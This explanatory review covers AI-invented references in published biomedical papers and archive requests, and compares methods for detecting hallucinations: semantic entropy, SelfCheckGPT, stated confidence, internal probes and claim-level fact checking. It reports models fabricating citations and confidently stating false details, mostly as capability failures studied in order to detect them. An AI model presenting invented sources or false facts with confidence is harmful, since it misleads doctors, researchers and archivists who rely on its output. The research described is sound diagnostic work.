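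The task may have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself an invented one that had been published, so there may be no paper that fits the gap exactly. The models rarely reproduced these invented references and generally made up different ones. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, so a reference with every field correct could still be irrelevant.

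None of these studies tested people. Few doctors could write out a paper's full author list and PubMed number from memory, so GPT-5.5's 48.1% is probably far above what any doctor would score. But a doctor who couldn't remember would normally look the paper up, while GPT-5.5 declined fewer than 3% of the requests.

### Invented references in published papers

Topaz also led an audit that appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in early 2026, up to 18 February.

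The program first looked up each reference's PubMed number and checked whether the paper with that number matched the reference's details. If it didn't, and the mismatch remained unexplained after a series of filters, the program searched four databases for the title. It counted a title as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if it existed under a different number.

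In one paper about a type of bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the fabricated references matched the paper's narrow topic and credited real urologists. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references.

The researchers validated their system on 500 records and reported a precision of 91%, so about 9 in every 100 references it labelled as fabricated were not fabricated. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026) that considerable detail about the methods was missing. She wanted to know more about how the researchers had designed the system and corrected its errors.

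False alarms alone can't explain the increase. A precision of 91% implies about 364 false alarms among the 4,046 references. If these were spread evenly over all the papers, there would be about 1.5 per 10,000. The audit found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026, so false alarms could account for more than a third of the early rate but less than 3% of the later one. Removing them would make the relative increase larger.

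The validation did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed, and the number is probably large. The audit covered only references with a PubMed number, which excluded 28.5 million of the 125.6 million references. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so the system could catch only invented references that carried another paper's number.

### Subtracting the errors that came before chatbots

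In the same month, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) published *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, another audit, which does not require deciding which individual references are invented. They examined 111 million references from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The collections are arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

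They first searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic references and repaired badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, and a Google Scholar search found some of these.

A real reference can fail every search because its title is garbled or no catalogue lists the work. Some references already failed for these reasons in papers written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat this earlier rate as a baseline and count only the excess. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 references are unmatched in papers from 2021, and 18 in papers from 2025. Counting every unmatched reference as invented would give a rate of 1.8% for 2025, while subtracting the baseline gives 0.3%.

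By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations in the four collections for all of 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

This method handles false alarms better because it doesn't need to identify them. Whatever their cause, they cancel out in the subtraction as long as they are as common as before. The *Lancet* audit has to classify each reference correctly, and its average precision over three years is a poor guide to its precision in 2023, when fabrications were rare and false alarms probably made up a larger share of the flagged references. However, subtraction can't show which references are invented, so an editor can't use it to correct a paper.

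Subtraction also depends on the baseline staying the same. Papers from 2025 cite very recent work that catalogues may not yet have added, and these missing entries could look like a rise in invented references. The Google Scholar search should reduce the problem. The method can also miss invented references, because it accepts any reference whose title exists, even if its authors are invented.

The two audits give very different rates for the same archive. Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% in August 2025 is roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 in the last three months of that year. The missing PubMed numbers probably explain much of this gap, and a shift in the baseline could explain some of it.

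### What caused the rise

Neither audit can prove that language models invented the references. The *Lancet* researchers list deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts) as other possible causes. Changes in which journals the archive includes could also have contributed.

Zhao and colleagues also found more hallucinated citations in papers whose wording suggested AI use, and in fields where such wording was common (the correlation across fields was 0.44). This is some evidence that language models are the cause, but authors can have AI polish their English and still find their own references. Authors who are short of time or experience may also be more likely both to use AI and to check references carelessly. The strongest argument that language models are the cause is that the increase in all four collections came after the models arrived,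 and that models are known to produce exactly this kind of error.

Columbia Nursing describes the rate of invented references as stable throughout 2023, with a sharp rise from mid-2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The *Lancet* researchers attribute the delay to the months that journals take to publish a paper. Publication time can't fully explain it, because Zhao and colleagues found the steepest growth from mid-2024 in preprints too, which appear soon after submission. They suggest that the later growth reflects AI tools that search the web and compile citations automatically.

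If so, some of the invented references came from systems that could search, and the count doesn't measure closed-book recall. The audits also count only the inventions that authors failed to remove, so the rate in what models produce could be much higher than the 0.27% found in published papers.

Editors and reviewers remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed into journals 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained in the published versions. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the research.

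Invented references can also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it consistently, so an invented title could eventually pass their check if enough authors copied it.

### Real papers in the wrong place

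A reference can also be misleading when the paper exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. A catalogue search can show only whether the source exists, so someone has to read the paper to check whether it supports the claim.

News coverage can confuse the two. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a September 2026 study by Shin and colleagues as evidence that models now cite real papers for claims those papers don't make. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews using web search, then checked all 8,050 references. They found problems with 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's.

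Most of the errors (77%) were "misattribution", which in this study meant that a valid PubMed number led to a different article from the one in the reference. A reader who looked up the title might still find the right paper, with findings that support the claim. The figures therefore show that the models often gave wrong identifiers, but they don't measure how often the models misrepresented a source.

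The study suggests how much search reduces outright invention. Only 0.6% of the errors were fabricated references, which works out to fewer than 2 per 1,000 references even for the model with the most errors. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 invented about a fifth of the references it gave in the 26-model test. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

Some tools with search do worse. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that such systems fabricated 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited. Shi et al., in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, found rates of 2.9% to 36.8% in six AI systems that write medical research papers. By contrast, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, confirmed no fabrications among 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. They did not test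 whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims.

Human authors are a relevant comparison because they too normally have access to the sources. Systematic reviews cited by the *Lancet* researchers found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles, CIDRAP reports. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem than completely invented ones and much harder to detect.

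### Requests for records that never existed

Historians also cite unpublished letters, reports and photographs, which are much harder to check than journal articles. Often only one copy exists, with no identifier to search for, and an archive's catalogue may describe a box or file without listing each of its documents. A record may therefore exist even if a search doesn't find it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned users of its archives about references from chatbots in December 2025 (Library Learning Space, 2026). Its *Important notice* describes invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. Vergano gives the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository" as an example of such a platform in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*.

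Claude Opus 4.8 declined more than half of the requests for medical references, so the ICRC overstates when it also says that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. But a model that does answer has little information about rare documents. Few texts mention any particular letter, while the usual form of an archival reference appears in thousands of footnotes. A model can therefore learn how a reference should look without learning which records exist.

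The ICRC recommends checking references by searching its online catalogue and inventories, asking its archivists, and consulting published works that cite its records accurately. If that doesn't settle the matter, a researcher may have to look into the reference's administrative history. For example, if a chatbot attributes a 1944 letter to a series of files kept by an office that opened in 1951, the reference must be wrong. If the dates and the office fit but the letter isn't in the file, the reference could still be real, because someone may have misfiled the letter or another institution may hold it.

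The ICRC also tells users that a missing document doesn't mean it is withholding information. Its archive holds records of wars and prisoners, so a plausible but false reference could look like evidence of a cover-up.

These checks take staff time. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. Her library plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and will probably limit the time it spends on verification. The library estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of those questions contain invented citations, so the figure doesn't measure how often models invent archival records. Researchers could measure this by asking models for documents in a collection whose catalogue lists every item.

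## Detection from the model itself: repeated answers, stated confidence and internal activity

A model that invents a reference often gives a different one when someone repeats the request. Researchers have used this inconsistency to test for invented details without a catalogue or answer key. They have also looked for signs of invention in the model's stated confidence and internal activity. These methods catch many invented details, but they do much worse when a model gives the same false detail every time.

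### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which *Nature* published in 2024. The calculation has three steps:

1. A program puts the same question to the model several times (ten in most of the original tests). The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers can differ.
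2. A language model sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as the same answer.
3. The program calculates the entropy over the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

Suppose a model is asked ten times what day the powers at the Congress of Vienna signed the Final Act. Seven answers give 9 June 1815, two give 19 June and one gives 8 June. The table compares this result with the two extremes. Its values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

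| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same date | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Split 7, 2 and 1 | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.80 |
| All give different dates | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

The result would still be 0.80 if seven answers had given the wrong date of 19 June and only two had given the right one. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning, and a user has to choose the entropy above which to distrust an answer.

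Sorting by meaning matters because a model can word one answer in many ways. If all ten answers gave 9 June in different words, an entropy calculated over exact wordings would be 2.30, the same as for ten different dates.

The example uses the "discrete" version of the method, which counts the answers in each group and so works with any chatbot. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answers. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

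The sorting can go wrong with dates. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation.

### The original tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, Google searches, the life sciences and simple arithmetic. They removed the passages that accompany some of the questions, so the models had to answer the factual questions from memory. They measured how well each method gave wrong answers higher scores than right ones using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

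Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. These results include every wrong answer, even consistent errors that semantic entropy was not designed to detect, so the researchers regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects arbitrary errors.

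The biomedical questions came from BioASQ, an annual challenge in the life sciences. One was about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. Llama 2 70B first answered that it regulates the mTOR pathway. When asked again, the model variously said that the protein organizes the cell's skeleton, controls an enzyme involved in making eggs and sperm, or regulates fat metabolism in the liver. Each answer sounds like a textbook sentence, and a reader who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it, but the disagreement between them revealed the problem. The average of 0.790 covers all five question sets, however, and does not measure accuracy in medicine.

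Longer answers need extra steps because two biographies of the same person can differ simply by covering different parts of that person's life. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, then split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average entropy over its questions.

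Semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The researchers also measured how accurate the remaining claims were after discarding the most suspicious ones. Semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy when less than 20% of the claims were discarded, and another method did slightly better from that point on. The test shows that the approach can work on paragraphs, but 150 claims from one model are too few to establish a reliable detection rate.

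### SelfCheckGPT and later comparisons

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, also relies on repeated answers. It checks one answer by comparing it with several others to the same request. *BEACON* (2026) lists three ways to compare them: similarity of meaning, the probability that one text contradicts another, and word overlap. The method can check a long answer sentence by sentence and needs only the text of the answers.

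SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy treat a minority answer differently. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the Final Act dates from 8 June, and ten further answers split 7, 2 and 1 as before. Nine of the ten contradict 8 June, whereas only three would contradict 9 June. SelfCheckGPT would therefore rate 8 June as much more suspicious, but the semantic entropy of the ten answers is 0.80 whichever date the user was given.

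This difference may help explain why SelfCheckGPT did better than semantic entropy on newer models in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 detection methods on 17 sets of questions and tasks. Of these sets, TriviaQA, which consists of short trivia questions, comes closest to testing plain recall. Across five Llama and Qwen models, the version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.92 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, although both methods used the same five repeated answers.

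How researchers apply a method can matter as much as which one they choose. Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.71 for semantic entropy with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues measured 0.91 for the same model and source of questions in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). Differences in how many repeated answers they used, how they sorted them by meaning and which questions they selected could all contribute to the gap. Semantic entropy scored only 0.595 in *BEACON*, and SelfCheckGPT 0.579, but that paper promotes a rival method, which combines 31 signals and reached 0.825 in its best run.

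The largest model Li and colleagues tested was Llama 3.3 70B, far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Comparing repeated answers may be better or worse at exposing errors in Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, depending largely on how often those models repeat their mistakes.

### When the same false detail comes back every time

A model that answers "19 June 1815" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of 0, just like one that gives the right date ten times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much such errors hurt detection. They collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions from four models, then generated 15 further answers to each question. They classed an error as repeated if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as varying otherwise. The table shows the range of AUCs across the four models and two sets of questions.

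| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that showed no variation between answers. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't look for variation, yet they were also worse at detecting repeated errors than other errors. Probes, the classifiers that read a model's internal activity, held up best. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that generate text by diffusion, which refines a whole passage in stages instead of adding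 one word at a time.

The overall AUC of a method is a weighted average of its AUCs on the two kinds of error. If r is the share of errors that are repeated,

AUC = r × AUC on repeated errors + (1 − r) × AUC on varying errors

For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, semantic entropy has an AUC of 0.52 on repeated errors and 0.92 on varying ones. Its overall AUC would be 0.84 if 20% of the errors were repeated and 0.68 if 60% were. Tan and colleagues compared nine Llama and Qwen models of different sizes and found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Repeated errors must therefore make up a growing share of the total, so the method can get worse as models get better.

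Estimates of the share of errors that models make with high certainty vary widely because studies count different things. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined errors on questions that the models could answer correctly in other conditions, and found that 10 to 40% were made with high certainty. *HACK* (2025) found 9 to 43%, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten further attempts. Among answers that the models rated at least 95% probable, agreement between repeated answers was barely better than chance at detecting errors, with AUCs of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen 8B.

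Kim and colleagues tested whether any change in wording, instructions or settings produced the right answer. For 36% of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B got wrong, no change did, and the models never expressed doubt. This figure would include a question to which a model gave ten different wrong dates, which semantic entropy would easily detect, so it isn't a rate of repeated errors.

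The 36% fell to 4% when one of the instructions allowed the models to say "I don't know". In most of the other cases, the models now admitted uncertainty at least once, though not necessarily every time. Kim and colleagues do not report how many correct answers were lost as a result. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the errors that remained, though the rate varied greatly between methods.

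Their results also raise a doubt about published detection scores. The same seven methods gave their highest suspicion scores to questions on which the model would admit uncertainty. A detector can therefore score well largely by flagging questions on which a simple instruction would have led the model to admit that it was unsure.

It is not yet clear why models repeat some errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause could be misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. If many websites copied the wrong date for a battle, for example, a model would learn it as firmly as a correct one.

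### Measuring stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes much less computation than asking the same question ten times, but the stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

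Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 95% confidence in 60 answers and gets 45 of them (75%) right. It states 70% confidence in the other 40 and gets 26 (65%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 points. Weighted by each group's share of the answers, the calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points.

A low calibration error isn't enough to detect invented details. If the same model had stated 71% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero, since 71 of the 100 answers are right, but a user couldn't tell which 29 were wrong. Studies therefore also report the AUC, which depends only on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

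Much of the research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. Farquhar and colleagues describe its two main methods. In P(True), the model sees a question with several of its own answers and judges whether one of them is true or false. The probability it gives to the word "true" is its confidence score. For P(IK), short for "I know", the researchers trained the model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly.

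P(True) averaged 0.698 in the *Nature* study, well below semantic entropy, but it seemed to improve with model size. Li and colleagues' later results on TriviaQA partly fit that trend. With Llama 3.3 70B, a similar self-evaluation method scored 0.86 and semantic entropy scored 0.70. But self-evaluation scored 0.88 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so size can't be the only factor.

A chatbot can also tell the user how confident it is, as in "I am 90% sure", which neither method uses. Li and colleagues conclude that such statements are a poor guide to the truth. On TriviaQA, their AUC ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3 8B to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama 3.3 70B, however, stated confidence reached 0.80, higher than either SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy, and it required one extra question rather than five extra answers.

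### Confidence in medicine and in newer models

Studies of stated confidence in medicine often use questions about images, such as X-rays, so their results reflect both image interpretation and recall. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that no wording of the request consistently improved calibration. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all. Confidence based on repeated answers was better calibrated than stated confidence but required more computation. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which stated confidence was poorly calibrated unless the model received extra training for the purpose.

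Findings from small models may not apply to the leading ones. Gemini 4 Carbon declines many questions on the AA-Omniscience benchmark and rarely gives a wrong answer, so it must have a fairly good signal of when it is likely to be wrong. That signal determines whether the model answers, but any confidence percentage it states in the text may still be inaccurate.

There is some evidence that recent models are overconfident when they judge whether other models' texts contain hallucinations. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the mistaken judgments of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol were most common in the highest band of confidence, as were their correct ones, so a user could not have found the mistakes by looking for low confidence. Judging a text is different from recalling a fact, and the result may not carry over to the models' own answers about drugs or treaties.

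### Features for familiar names

A model's internal activity contains some information that is missing from its answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such information with sparse autoencoders. These tools break a network's activity at each word into a large set of patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a tone.

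The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features in the models' internal activity that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. One feature was active on known names of all four types, and another on unknown names, including slightly altered versions of famous ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

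These features influence whether the model answers. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature instead, the model invented facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, although it had previously declined the same question. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

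Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. To answer a question about a player, later parts of the network collect stored facts from the position of the player's name in the text. The "unknown" feature reduces how much they draw on that position. The researchers found that the features existed in the model before chat training, which suggests that chat training taught the model to use them to decline questions.

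The default refusal that Anthropic found in Claude works similarly, and a familiar name can switch it off even when the model lacks the requested detail. This is likely to happen in medicine and history. For example, a model will have seen the drug warfarin mentioned many thousands of times, but perhaps never its interaction with a rarely used antifungal. The drug's name alone would be enough to switch off the refusal, and the model would answer.

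For the same reason, a familiarity feature is poor at detecting individual false details. It would be active for the Congress of Vienna whether the model then gave the date as 9 June or 19 June. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers, measured just before the model began to answer. The best feature in an earlier Gemma model had an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

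When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. The internal features distinguished known from unknown names much better than its answers did.

### Probes that flag names and dates

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to mark invented names, dates and references while the model is writing. A probe is a very small addition to the model. At each token (a word or piece of a word), it multiplies the numbers in one layer of the network by a set of learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. The highest probability within a name or date becomes its score, since a phrase such as "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits.

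Training requires text with the invented details marked. The researchers wrote more than 20,000 prompts about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and references, and told the models to include as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and reference in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. The main training set, which also included some short trivia answers, had about 25,000 samples.

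The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The "adapted" probe also makes small changes to the model itself, using a method called LoRA. The last column shows how many invented details were caught when the threshold was set to flag 10% of genuine details.

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUC | Simple probe, AUC | Adapted probe, AUC | Caught by adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
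| HealthBench (health conversations) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |

The HealthBench row matters most for medicine, because the researchers had not trained the probes on its questions. The adapted probe did as well there as on LongFact, while semantic entropy did worse. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, but the latter scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia than the trivia-trained probes.

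These results seem to contradict the *Nature* study, in which semantic entropy beat a classifier based on internal activity. But that classifier was much simpler. It was trained on 400 examples per question set and used only activity from the final layer, while Obeso and colleagues used about 60 times as many examples, marked detail by detail. They also applied their version of semantic entropy to long answers, for which the method was not originally designed.

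A probe that catches 71% of invented details still leaves much for a reader to check. Suppose a long answer about a disease contains 50 names, dates and doses, 5 of them invented. On average, the probe would flag about 3.6 of the invented details and 4.5 of the 45 genuine ones. More than half of its warnings would be false alarms, and it would usually miss at least one invented detail.

The labels are also imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled details. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as unsupported. Claude labeled the test answers using the same procedure, so the AUCs partly measure agreement with its judgments. It also labeled details as invented when it found too little evidence for them. A true fact about an obscure patient group or a minor treaty could therefore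 be labeled as invented, and the probe might learn to treat rare facts as false.

Some errors contain no invented name. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" combines a real drug with a real mutation, and only the link between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge such errors as the main conceptual limit of their approach, although Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase when it couldn't trace an error to one name.

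In another experiment, the system stopped an answer and replaced it with "I don't know" as soon as the probe's score passed a threshold. Without this monitoring, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for practical use.

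### Cost, access and blind spots

The table compares six methods, using results from Li and colleagues. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model gave its own words, on average. The probe is SAPLMA, one of several probes in the study. The times are for Llama 3.2 3B on one graphics processor and include generating any extra answers the method needs.

| Method | Access needed | Time for 100 answers | AUC on TriviaQA, five models | Errors it tends to miss |
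|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 11 seconds | 0.58–0.83 | Those the model states confidently |
| Self-evaluation | Word probabilities | 174 seconds | 0.76–0.88 | Those the model also judges true |
| Perplexity | Word probabilities | 4.5 seconds | 0.76–0.91 | False details with a high probability |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 441 seconds | 0.72–0.92 | Repeated errors |
| Semantic entropy | Text, for the discrete version | 444 seconds | 0.70–0.79 | Repeated errors |
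| Probe | Internal activity and labelled examples | 4.6 seconds | 0.83–0.92 | Errors unlike those in its training data |

The AUCs slightly overstate how well weak methods perform. Li and colleagues used the test results to decide whether a high score should count as a sign of truth or of error, so a method whose scores pointed the wrong way would still get an AUC above 0.5. The time given for the probe also excludes the work of labelling its training examples, which can be considerable for long answers.

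Methods based on repeated answers took about 100 times as long as perplexity and were not clearly more accurate. With Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity had an AUC of 0.91, about the same as the best version of SelfCheckGPT and the probe. With Qwen3 8B, its AUC was only 0.76, so perplexity doesn't work equally well for every model. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) developed a method that uses the average and highest uncertainty over the words of a single answer. Across ten models and eight sets of questions, they also found no statistically significant difference between their method and those that use repeated answers.

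The choice of detection method depends more on access to the model than on cost. Users of a commercial chatbot usually see only its text, so they can rely only on stated confidence and repeated answers. The company that runs the model can also read its internal activity and could build a probe into the product.

Obeso and colleagues ran each model's answers through other models and found that a probe on one model could detect inventions in another's text, typically with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than a probe on the model that wrote it. A hospital without access to a closed chatbot's internal activity could therefore check the chatbot's answers with a probe on an open model. The probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model lacks some of the true facts that a larger one recalls.

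A second model also helps detect repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5 14B consistently repeated a false answer. Tan and colleagues raised the AUC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 by combining a probe on the model that gave the answer with one on a different model.

Widely shared falsehoods are harder to detect because different models learn them from the same sources. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On these questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.60 across the five models, while the probe reached 0.75 to 0.86. But Li and colleagues had trained the probe on other questions from the same set, so it could have learned to recognize this kind of misconception. It might still classify a medical myth or a false date unlike any of its training examples as a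 well-remembered fact.

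## Checking claims against outside sources

Semantic entropy and probes can miss a false detail that a model has learned as firmly as a true one. Comparing the answer with a book, an article or a database can expose the error, because the evidence doesn't come from the model. The result depends on how the checker splits the answer into claims, where it looks and what it concludes when it finds no evidence.

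### Splitting an answer into claims

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, each with a single piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "He died there in 1858" becomes "John Snow died in London in 1858."
3. Search for evidence in a chosen set of sources.
4. Label the claim supported, contradicted or not found.
5. Count the labels.

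A language model usually does the splitting and rewriting, and it is fairly good at both. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, 13 didn't make sense on their own, and the model had missed three claims. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary answers, found problems in 11 of 120 passages. Most were minor, and nearly half were slight changes of meaning.

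Splitting a sentence into separate claims helps most when it contains several facts. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting raised a checking program's accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on complex scientific statements, but by only 0.2 points on simple ones. Splitting can also do harm, because a fragment may lose a condition from the full sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports losses of up to 7.4 points. When *VeriFact* (2025) checked clinical summaries against patients' records, its agreement with clinicians was 92.7% on whole sentences and 88.8% on atomic claims.

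### FActScore and SAFE

Much of this work goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and human checkers compared each atomic claim with Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the average share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, excluding requests it declined. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT answered from memory, and its score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those at the start.

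About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so judging each sentence as a whole would have obscured which claims were supported. When two people labelled the same claims, they agreed on 96% of those from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. Their reported error rate of less than 2% is the gap between a system's estimated and true overall scores, so mistakes on individual claims can cancel out. For example, labelling InstructGPT's claims at random would have put its score at 50%, 7.5 points from its true score, even though half the labels would have been wrong.

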